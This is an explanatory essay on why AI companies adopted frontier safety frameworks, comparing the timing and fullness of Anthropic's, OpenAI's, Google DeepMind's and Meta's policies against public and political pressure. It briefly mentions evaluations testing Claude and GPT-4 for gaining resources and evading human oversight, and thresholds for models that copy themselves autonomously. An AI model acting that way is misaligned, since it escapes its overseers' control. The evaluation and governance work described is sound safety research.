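# Differences between AI companies in adopting safety frameworks as evidence about public pressure

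## What safety frameworks are and how comparing companies could show why they were adopted

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company explains how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Anthropic released the first one on 19 September 2023, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Companies give their frameworks different names, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework. Twelve companies had a framework by late 2025, and more than half of these frameworks were published that year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

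No law required a safety framework when the first companies published theirs. One explanation is public pressure, meaning demands and scrutiny, without legal force, from politicians, governments, news media, campaigners and voters. Companies faced very different amounts of this pressure, at least from the West. If it mattered, companies that faced more of it should have behaved differently from those that faced less. Testing this requires knowing how much pressure each company faced, when it adopted a framework, and how much the framework commits it to. The adoption date is the framework's first public release, since a promise to write one doesn't count as adoption.

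### What a framework contains

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and has tracked them since. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares all twelve. Each starts from a list of risk domains, usually chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. A few companies list less common risks. Google DeepMind covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Nvidia includes unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, includes child sexual exploitation.

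Capability tests show how close a model has come to these dangers. Before release, and often during training, the company's staff or outside testers try to get the model to do dangerous things. A careless test makes a model look weaker than it is, so seven of the twelve companies commit to drawing out the model's full abilities. The company then compares the results with its thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which it must have stronger safeguards. Nine frameworks contain capability thresholds; those of Cohere, Nvidia and the South Korean company Naver do not. The safeguards include security measures to stop thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and restrictions on use, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

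The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the rule that ties a threshold to its safeguards an if-then commitment. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI says it does "not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold until" it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model reaches the next threshold, "Critical", if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

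Rules of this kind have affected what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models because the companies' own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon.

A framework may contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or deploying a model until the necessary safeguards exist. Meta's framework has three risk levels. At moderate risk, the company releases the model with suitable mitigations. At high risk, it does not release the model, and at critical risk, if it cannot mitigate the danger, "we will stop development". By METR's count, six frameworks have conditions for halting both development and deployment: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. Amazon, xAI and Naver have conditions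 only for halting deployment, Nvidia and the coding start-up Magic have them only for halting development, and Cohere has neither.

Frameworks also cover governance, meaning who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the leadership decides (with or without the group's participation), and a committee of the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. Google DeepMind named three internal councils in the second version of its framework and replaced them in the third with an unspecified "appropriate governance function".

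As that last change shows, companies revise these documents, so any claim about how much a company has promised needs a date. METR's list of versions of Anthropic's policy runs from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, with four versions between February and May 2026.

### What the companies promised, and when

The companies can all be compared against the dates of three public events. In July 2023 seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as security testing and the labelling of AI-generated content. These first-round signatories did not promise to adopt a framework. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, which was held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies, 01.AI, Magic,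 MiniMax and Nvidia, signed later, according to a comparison of the original names with METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of what each company has published. The UK government last added names to its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024) on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit.

The Seoul commitments are useful for comparison because companies under very different degrees of Western scrutiny made the same promise on the same day. The UK government's press release from that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East agree safety commitments* (2024), lists Zhipu from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Mistral from France alongside the large American developers.

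AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in an online archive of AI policy documents, has the wording. The signatories undertook to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the French summit, and to use it to demonstrate how they had met eight numbered commitments. Under these they would:

- assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training (I);
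- set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless they mitigate it, explain how they chose the thresholds, and give specific examples (II);
- describe the mitigations that would keep risks within the thresholds (III);
- lay down what they would do if a model reached a threshold (IV);
- keep improving their methods (V), and assign roles and resources for the work (VI);
- report publicly on all this (VII), and explain what part governments, academics and other outsiders play in it (VIII).

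In the fourth commitment, which has the strongest wording, signatories agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the extreme case where mitigations could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

The rest of the Seoul text gave companies a lot of leeway. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty. Companies could withhold information if its commercial sensitivity was out of proportion to its benefit to society, and they could change their approach later if they publicly explained why. The text also covers only "frontier" models, which match or exceed the most advanced models in existence, so a signatory well behind the leaders could argue that none of its models were covered yet. A company could also publish a framework that fell short of what it had signed. Signatories agreed to set thresholds and to be ready to halt both development and deployment, but by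 METR's count, three of the twelve frameworks have no capability thresholds, and half lack one or both of the halting conditions.

A company that published a safety framework after May 2024 may have done so because it had promised to in Seoul. In that case, public pressure, if it had any effect, may have influenced the decision to sign, so signing and publishing need to be examined separately. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework that METR counted. All twenty had made the same promise, so the promise alone cannot explain why some kept it and others did not.

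### How to measure fullness

A framework can be two pages of general aims or forty pages of specific rules. Fullness here means how much a framework specifies and commits to, not whether the company follows it. The most detailed measure of fullness comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

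The criteria fall under four dimensions. Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for and how. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will tolerate and how it defines its thresholds. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Each framework is scored 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0% means the document does not mention the matter, and 50% means it covers the matter moderately but leaves important gaps. Firm language such as "we will" scores higher than loose language such as "we may consider". For example, on whether the company has an executive in charge of risk, Anthropic scores 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, three companies score 25% for something similar, and the other eight score 0%.

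The researchers averaged the criteria within each dimension, weighting them by importance, and then weighted the four dimensions equally. OpenAI scored 35%, 38%, 28% and 32%, for a total of 33%.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
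| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The scores are low because the criteria are deliberately demanding. A company that adopted the best practice found among its peers on each criterion would still score only 54%. For comparing companies, their ranking matters more than their absolute scores, but the ranking is only moderately reliable.

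The scores measure what companies write in their frameworks, not what they do. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. A company that is careful in practice but has a thin framework would score badly. The scores also don't reflect whether a commitment is any good. A company gets credit for having a threshold even if it is set so high that a dangerous model would fall below it.

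Small gaps between the scores mean very little. One researcher made the initial scores for three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two colleagues reviewed all the scores, and they accept that reasonable people could score a passage differently. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), outside experts graded frameworks under the same four headings but used their own judgement instead of fixed weights. They gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D, so Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind in the earlier scores disappears. The finding that Anthropic and OpenAI rank highest seems solid, since both exercises reached it. The institute's grades are an imperfect measure of how complete a framework is, though, because the Chinese companies Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud each got a D− without having published one,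 partly in recognition of their safety teams.

G42's third place should be discounted more because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the researchers disclose in a footnote. People who have their own list of what a good framework should contain will tend to write one that scores well on it, even when they act in good faith.

The last difficulty is timing, which may be the most serious one for the question of adoption. SaferAI scored the versions in force when it did its work, such as Anthropic's version 2.2 of May 2025, not the documents the companies first released. Anthropic had by then had twenty months to revise its framework, while xAI, which issued a draft in February 2025 and a final version that August, had had far fewer. A high score in 2025 could reflect a framework that was full at adoption or a thin one that the company improved later.

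### The logic of a natural experiment

The clearest test of whether public pressure causes AI companies to adopt safety frameworks would be to take many similar companies, randomly choose half, and have politicians and journalists pressure only those. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers look for a natural experiment, a situation in which circumstances have exposed some cases but not others to a possible cause.

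The textbook case is John Snow's study of cholera in London in 1854. Two water companies served the same districts, often the same streets. Only one had moved its intake up the Thames, away from the city's sewage. Households had mostly not chosen their supplier with health in mind, and both companies served rich and poor. So when many more people died in the houses with the dirtier water, Snow could attribute the difference to the water.

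In this comparison, the suspected cause is public pressure and the outcome is adoption, meaning whether a company published a framework, how soon, and how fully. The counterfactual is what the same company would have done under less pressure. No one can observe that, so a less exposed company has to stand in for it, as one set of London houses stood in for the other. This works only if the two companies are otherwise alike. A confounder is a difference between them that affects both exposure to pressure and adoption, so that the two go together even if neither causes the other.

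The comparison of AI companies is rough by Snow's standard, because nothing resembling chance decided which companies faced pressure. A company attracts politicians and reporters because it is large or American, has the most capable models, or has founders who talk about danger, and each of these traits could also lead it to write a framework without that attention. Capability is the most obvious confounder. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers of less capable models may face less external pressure to document their risk management. These developers also have less to document, since they have little reason to plan for a model that can help someone build a weapon when their own models are far from being able to.

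The other weakness is that there are too few companies to match closely. Sorting twenty companies by whether they are American, whether they build frontier models and whether their founders warned early about AI gives eight groups, with two or three companies in each on average and probably none in some, so a company's closest match may be a poor one. Chance is a smaller concern. If exposure had no bearing on the order of adoption, the three most exposed of the twenty companies would be the first three to adopt only about once in 1,140 times, so that result would be hard to dismiss as luck.

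The companies also watched each other. Later adopters could read Anthropic's framework before writing their own, and METR offered example drafts to anyone interested. Pressure on one company may therefore have led others to adopt frameworks. That would make companies under less pressure look more willing to adopt them than they were, and a comparison between companies would understate the effect of pressure.

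### Four predictions

With those reservations, the pressure explanation still makes four predictions that the record could contradict.

If public pressure drove adoption, more exposed companies should have adopted frameworks earlier. This prediction is the easiest to check, because publication dates are public. It is also the easiest to explain another way, since the companies with the most capable models were among the most exposed. The informative cases are those where exposure and other motives did not coincide, such as a heavily scrutinised company that was slow to adopt a framework, or a company whose founder worried about AI long before politicians raised the issue.

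If public pressure drove adoption, companies more exposed to it should also have adopted frameworks more fully. As a first check, SaferAI's table has two prominent American developers at the top, which fits this prediction, but G42, far from Washington and Brussels, is third, which fits it less well. The prediction is also weaker than it seems, because companies can be pressed to publish a framework without being pressed to make it demanding. A company that only wants to quieten its critics might manage it with a short, vague document. A company under little scrutiny might even write a more ambitious framework because, as Stelling and colleagues observe, it would face less pressure to carry it out.

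If public pressure drives adoption, companies should adopt frameworks after moments of pressure, such as a hearing, a summit or a wave of bad press. Comparing each company before and after such a moment removes confounders that stay fixed, like nationality. But frameworks take months to write, and a company that had already decided to publish might well hold the document back for a summit where ministers would praise it. A cluster of releases around a deadline is therefore good evidence that the deadline affected timing, but much weaker evidence that the companies would otherwise have published nothing.

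Finally, if companies adopted frameworks because of public pressure, their commitments should weaken when that pressure falls. This prediction separates the explanations better than the others do, since a company that wrote its framework out of concern about capable models ought to tighten it as models improve. The Future of Life Institute found that by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic mainly cited a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what all the leading developers do and one that slowed down alone would fall behind. Fear of competitors could therefore produce that retreat even if public pressure stayed the same. The same companies were also publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines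 in the United States and the European Union approached, so a framework can lose its pause commitment while gaining detail elsewhere. A fair test needs evidence of falling pressure that does not come from the companies' own behaviour. Otherwise, a defender of the pressure explanation could explain any broken promise by assuming that pressure had dropped.

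## Anthropic and OpenAI, the first two adopters in 2023

Anthropic and OpenAI were the first two companies to adopt safety frameworks, but in the opposite order from what the pressure explanation predicts. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI followed on 18 December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. For most of that year, OpenAI was the best-known AI company in the world. It had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, journalists wrote about it constantly, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, answered senators' questions about AI regulation on 16 May 2023. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, was little known outside the industry.

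Anthropic was less famous than OpenAI in 2023 and mostly escaped attention from the press and the public, but the gap in political attention was smaller. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined OpenAI's Sam Altman at a White House meeting of AI executives in May, and both companies made the White House commitments in July. That month Amodei also told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks.

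### METR's idea and Anthropic's early promise

The idea of a safety framework came from outside both companies. METR's policy director, Chris Painter, recalled in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that METR worked out the if-then commitments it would ask of companies in early 2023, with advice from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and others. METR was then called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano had founded. METR became independent and took its present name in December 2023.

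Painter's "early 2023" is vague and was said two years later, but a statement from the time narrows the date. On 8 March 2023 Anthropic announced that it would soon make public commitments to develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards. It also planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. The forum post *Has Anthropic already made the externally legible commitments* (2024) quotes the announcement. On 17 March Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, reported that her team was working with both Anthropic and OpenAI as an outside evaluator. The team had tested Claude and GPT-4 for the ability to gain resources and evade human oversight.

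Anthropic therefore promised something close to a safety framework fourteen weeks after the release of ChatGPT, before most of that spring's political events. The open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development came out two weeks after the promise, and Altman testified ten weeks after it. The political attention that came later cannot explain the promise. ChatGPT is harder to rule out as a cause. It drew public attention to AI, but it also showed people in the field that capable models would spread quickly and that companies would race to build them. Any of this could have made METR's work seem urgent, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which did.

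The idea of a safety framework became a written document between March and September 2023. Researchers were by then discussing how to test models for dangerous capabilities. In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that developers could unintentionally produce models skilled in deception, hacking or weapons design. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* recounts how ARC Evals helped Anthropic write the first version of its framework. METR now describes that version as the pilot for the whole approach.

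Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, helped METR work out how to present the idea. In his October 2023 essay *We're not ready*, he wrote that he had spent much of the previous few months trying to get companies to adopt such policies. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Anthropic was probably the easiest company to approach, for reasons unrelated to pressure from the press or politicians.

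METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general idea a week after Anthropic's release. It contains most of what later frameworks cover: capability limits, protections, tests, a planned response and accountability.

The proposal was meant to appeal to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought the worries were premature. If dangerous capabilities never appeared, a company would never have to stop development. METR wrote that it had been consulting "several parties" and thought it realistic that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. OpenAI published its beta framework twelve weeks later.

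### What Anthropic gave as its reasons

Anthropic (2023) announced the policy on the grounds that more capable models would create economic and social value but also increasingly severe risks, a reason that does not refer to outside demands. In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that it had designed the commitments in the spirit of work by Christiano and ARC Evals, and of "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, the EU and the US. It also noted that the measures for its existing models overlapped substantially with what it had promised the White House in July. Anthropic thus presented governments as an influence on the policy's design but did not say that they had prompted it.

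A later statement from that autumn is more ambiguous. The British government asked leading developers to describe their safety policies before its AI summit in November, and Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* was part of the response. In it, Anthropic praised the government for advocating responsible scaling, agreed that such a protocol was key, said it would like all frontier developers to adopt one, and then wrote that "this motivated the publication" of its policy. "This" could refer to the government's advocacy or to Anthropic's own view. The second reading is more likely, since Anthropic had promised the policy in March and described itself in the same document as adopting it "unilaterally". A company writing to a government also has good reason to be gracious about the government's influence.

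Even on the second reading, politics mattered to the project. Anthropic wanted its competitors to follow, and METR hoped that voluntary policies would become a testing ground for regulation. In its September post, METR linked to a press release from a California state senator and a speech by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, both of which discussed responsible scaling. A company that expects rules may want to draft them first. That would be a kind of response to pressure on the whole industry, even if nobody had singled out Anthropic.

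By October, supporters of the policies were also arguing with campaigners. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, an Anthropic employee welcomed public advocacy for an AI pause but complained that it lacked a coherent policy, which he or she argued responsible scaling could supply. Christiano, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, wrote that the policies could create urgency about protective measures but could not replace regulation. METR revised its post on 26 October after readers worried that it was offering companies a way out of regulation. The revised paragraph describes the policies as a first step designed for safety-concerned companies, not for policymakers. Because METR edited that paragraph a month after publication, in response to critics, it is weaker evidence of the original intention.

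Painter's later account mostly describes what the policies did inside companies. Without a policy, he said, managers can treat safety and security teams as nice extras compared with the people who build products. Once a company says it will need certain protections before it can train a stronger model, those teams might one day delay the main business, so managers hire for them sooner. This benefit is plausible, and METR had it in mind in 2023, but it doesn't establish why Anthropic's leaders agreed.

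### OpenAI's path from October to December

OpenAI announced its plan five weeks after Anthropic published. *Frontier risk and preparedness*, dated 26 October 2023, introduced a Preparedness team under Aleksander Mądry and promised a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". On 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. On 6 December, Mądry described the Preparedness team's work to a Senate forum on AI in his *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023). OpenAI published the policy under its new name twelve days later.

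The board crisis cannot be why OpenAI decided to write a framework, because OpenAI had created the team and promised the policy 22 days before the dismissal. In October it had already listed persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous replication among the team's subjects. The December framework covers the same ground, with replication widened into "model autonomy". *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a newsletter article, nonetheless presented the framework as part of a retrenchment after the leadership shake-up.

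The November 2023 board crisis may have affected how OpenAI's framework divides power. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) lets the chief executive or a delegate make the decisions, but the board can reverse them and receives the relevant documents without having to ask. These provisions seem to address the board's complaint that it had been poorly informed. But OpenAI had already promised in October that the policy would include a governance structure. Only drafts from before 17 November could show how much changed, and OpenAI has not published any.

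The influence of government is easier to trace. OpenAI described its framework as one more way of meeting the commitments it had made to the White House in July. METR pointed out that those commitments already included testing models for self-replication, so they covered part of the framework's subject matter before Anthropic had published anything. On the day it announced the Preparedness team, OpenAI (2023) also released an update on its approach to frontier risk for the British summit, which opened on 1 November. The summit is by far the best explanation for the date of that announcement. No comparable event explains why the framework came out on 18 December, although OpenAI's head of Preparedness had just addressed senators, which gave the company some incentive to publish it soon.

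The remaining explanation is that OpenAI followed Anthropic's example. *OpenAI: Preparedness framework* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), posted the same day as the framework, called it OpenAI's responsible scaling policy under another name. OpenAI credited other organisations with publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies" and encouraged the rest of the industry to do the same, but it linked to METR's post rather than Anthropic's policy. METR had worked with both companies since at least March, so the frameworks could be similar because both drew on METR's idea, even if neither company copied the other. The five-week gap between the companies' announcements is also weak evidence. It is long enough for OpenAI to have announced a plan in response to Anthropic, but OpenAI may well have been looking for someone to lead the team before September.

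METR and the White House commitments probably both contributed to OpenAI's decision to have a framework, and the British summit gave the company a deadline for announcing it. Anthropic's release may have led OpenAI to move faster. OpenAI's later descriptions of the framework don't help much in weighing these influences. Its *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) presents the framework as progress on promises made at the British summit and at Seoul, even though the Seoul commitments came five months after OpenAI published the framework.

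### What the order of the two companies implies

That Anthropic adopted first is weak evidence on its own, since two companies can adopt in only two orders. Its March promise strengthens the evidence, because the gap between the companies grows from three months to more than seven when measured by their first public promises of a policy. Anthropic, the less famous company, committed itself before the political attention of 2023 had properly begun, while OpenAI did so after a Senate hearing, a set of White House commitments and an invitation to a summit.

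This is evidence against a strict version of the first prediction, in which more exposed companies always adopt frameworks earlier. It is consistent with a looser version, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both first-round signatories, had frontier models, and were far more exposed to Western politicians than most of the companies that later signed at Seoul. Perhaps once a company is under enough scrutiny, other factors determine how fast it moves. Pressure on OpenAI may also have affected Anthropic, which could see that any law prompted by ChatGPT would apply to Claude too.

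The two cases suggest that pressure explains OpenAI's adoption better than Anthropic's. Without the events of May to November 2023, Anthropic would still have promised a policy, had METR's help in writing it, and employed people who wanted it. There is no record of anything comparable at OpenAI before the summer. OpenAI might have published a framework without the pressure, given its work with METR, but it is easier to imagine the document arriving a year later.

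### The two first versions compared

Both companies wrote about catastrophes of roughly the same size, involving large numbers of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but they organised their policies differently.

Anthropic used a scale of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put its current model, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded half the time on a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. The assessment included abilities a model could gain from extra training costing less than 1% of the original training cost, because someone who stole the model could afford to do the same. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training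 any ASL-3 model.

OpenAI instead scored each of its four categories as low, medium, high or critical, once before safeguards (pre-mitigation) and once with them in place (post-mitigation). The pre-mitigation score describes the model at its most dangerous, including versions specially trained for misuse.

| | Anthropic, version 1.0 | OpenAI, beta |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Misuse for weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks; autonomous replication | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; persuasion; model autonomy |
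| Thresholds | ASL-3 defined, ASL-4 postponed | Four levels defined in every category |
| Testing during training | At every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | At every increase of more than twofold in effective compute |
| Condition for release | For ASL-3 models, expert testers fail to get catastrophic help from the model | Post-mitigation risk no higher than medium |
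| Condition for further development | Security measures for the model's level are in place | Post-mitigation risk no higher than high |
| Who decides | Board approves changes to the policy; a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance | Chief executive or delegate; board can reverse |

Anthropic tied its testing interval to a safety margin measured in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. It intended its tests to trigger while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided triggering the tests could then increase fourfold in effective compute before the next round and still fall short of that level. OpenAI tested more often but had no such calculation, and it left the numbers in its sample scorecard as "X%".

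In practice, the two frameworks differ most in their pause commitments. If a model could guide someone with an introductory biology course through making a known biological weapon, OpenAI would have rated it "high" before mitigation. OpenAI would have had to harden its security and hold back the release until safeguards lowered the risk to "medium", but its rule against further development applied only at "critical". Anthropic would almost certainly have classified the same model as ASL-3, and would have had to pause training unless it already had the security required for that level. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. OpenAI called pausing a last resort that might be necessary.

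Anthropic reserved the option to loosen its restrictions substantially if, for example, a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would first consult governments and make its case in public. METR had suggested a broader exception, under which a company could continue if its competitors' work was already unacceptably dangerous and it had exhausted its other options, provided it openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe.

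OpenAI's framework is clearer than Anthropic's about how decisions are made. It specifies who assembles the evidence, who advises, who decides and who can overrule the decision. Anthropic required its board to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it had set up to help govern the company, before approving changes to the policy. Its Responsible Scaling Officer had to report to the board and the Trust every quarter. Anthropic gave less detail about who would make the final decision on a particular model.

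The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, said that the document exceeded his expectations but was vague in several places, and that its critical thresholds seemed too high. For instance, a model reaches the critical threshold for autonomy when it can already survive and copy itself in the outside world with little instruction, and by then it may be too late to stop development safely.

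Anthropic's first framework had a stricter pause commitment and more exact testing rules, while OpenAI's covered more risks and explained its decisions better, so neither was clearly more complete. OpenAI was much more famous, but its framework was not more demanding. Even a more complete framework would have been hard to attribute to public pressure, because OpenAI had three more months and could learn from Anthropic's text.

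### Revisions up to mid-2025

Anthropic issued version 2.0 in October 2024 and smaller revisions in March and May 2025. The October version separated capability thresholds from the safeguards they require, and Anthropic said it now wanted its approach to be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". In biology, one threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, and a higher one covered models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. Automated AI research replaced self-replication among the main threats. Painter described a similar change in his own thinking, saying that once AI can speed up AI research, it becomes difficult to rule out any other danger.

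OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, appeared on 15 April 2025. It narrowed the tracked categories to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, dropping persuasion. In 2023 a model was critical if it could help anyone, even a person with no training, create a known weapon of mass destruction. That condition no longer appears in the critical level for biology and chemistry, as METR quotes the 2025 wording. Development of a model that would have been stopped under the 2023 beta could therefore have continued under the second version, provided OpenAI had safeguards for its release.

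Both companies reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a competitor went ahead without comparable ones, Anthropic in October 2024 and OpenAI in April 2025. These clauses are closer to METR's original exception than to the one for a rogue-state emergency in the first version of Anthropic's framework. They depend on what other developers do, regardless of what politicians or the public demand.

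## Google DeepMind and Meta, two highly exposed companies that adopted later

In September 2023, the month Anthropic published its policy, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI developers to set out their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI answered on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Inflection AI was a late addition. The request had no legal force, but every company received the same questions at about the same time, which is rare in this history.

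Donelan asked about nine areas, listed in the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). One was "responsible capability scaling", the government's name for roughly what a safety framework does. The government asked for any draft or final document on how the company managed increasingly capable systems, including the conditions under which it would consider continuing unsafe, according to the question as reproduced in Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* response.

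Only Anthropic had a published policy to send. The scores below come from *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 2023). Fifteen researchers compared the companies' answers with 42 practices that the government recommended that day.

| Company | Answer on capability scaling | Score on all 42 practices |
|---|---|---|
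| Anthropic | A published policy with thresholds | 82% |
| Google DeepMind | A sketch of an approach it was exploring | 75% |
| Microsoft | A reference to OpenAI's planned policy | 75% |
| OpenAI | A description of its planned policy | 74% |
| Amazon | No published policy | 58% |
| Meta | Its general safety work and the White House commitments | 48% |

The scores cover topics from data-centre security to the labelling of AI-generated images, so a company could score well without any thresholds. Microsoft did share one threshold-based rule with OpenAI. OpenAI described a joint Deployment Safety Board, through which the two companies decided whether to release any model above a certain capability level. GPT-4 was the first model the board reviewed. The board did not decide whether to train a model.

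Reviewers with stricter standards agreed on which companies ranked highest and lowest but disagreed about the middle. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* (2023), Nate Soares, who wanted AI development halted, called Google DeepMind's answer "low-content corporate platitudes". His colleague Matthew Gray had a higher opinion of it because Google DeepMind had discussed catastrophic misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, which Microsoft never mentioned. Both ranked Meta last, and the post describes the company as "fighting the brief at several points".

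Every company wrote something in response to the request, "even Meta", as the blog post *On the UK Summit* put it at the time. But a company without a framework could satisfy the government by describing its existing practices, and some companies took much longer than others to publish a framework. OpenAI published one seven weeks after the answers appeared, Google DeepMind after almost seven months, and Meta after fifteen months. METR lists Microsoft and Amazon after Meta. All of these companies had received the same request, so something else must explain most of the difference in speed.

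### Google DeepMind's framework and the Seoul summit

Google DeepMind already had the outline of a framework in October 2023. In its answer to Donelan, Google DeepMind (2023) said it was considering assigning each frontier model to a risk category before training, based on how well it expected the model to perform. After training, the company would apply the safeguards for that category and relax them only if an expert committee agreed. It was also developing tests for biosecurity, cyberattacks, persuasion and autonomous replication, although it thought current models were unlikely to need such measures.

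Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called it exploratory and said the company aimed to implement it fully by early 2025.

The document defines seven thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model reaches one threshold if it could enable an amateur to carry out a severe cyberattack, for instance on critical national infrastructure. It reaches another if it could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. To get warning before a model reached a threshold, Google DeepMind (2024) planned to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three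 months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

The framework also sets out five levels of security and four levels of safeguards for deployment. At the highest security level, staff generally cannot access a model's weights. But Google DeepMind left it to a later version to specify which level each dangerous capability would require. Its commitment to pause was also loose. If a model reached the warning stage before the safeguards were ready, the company would either halt development or deployment, or take additional measures, such as more precise tests, to make sure the model did not cross a threshold without safeguards.

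Zach Stein-Perlman titled his review *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, and Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework*. Mowshowitz pointed out that Google DeepMind had chosen a longer interval between tests than Anthropic or OpenAI, and only "aimed" to keep to it. The list of risks no longer included persuasion, although the company had tested Gemini 1.5 for it. He credited the framework with covering all of Google, whereas OpenAI's did not bind Microsoft, which had access to OpenAI's models.

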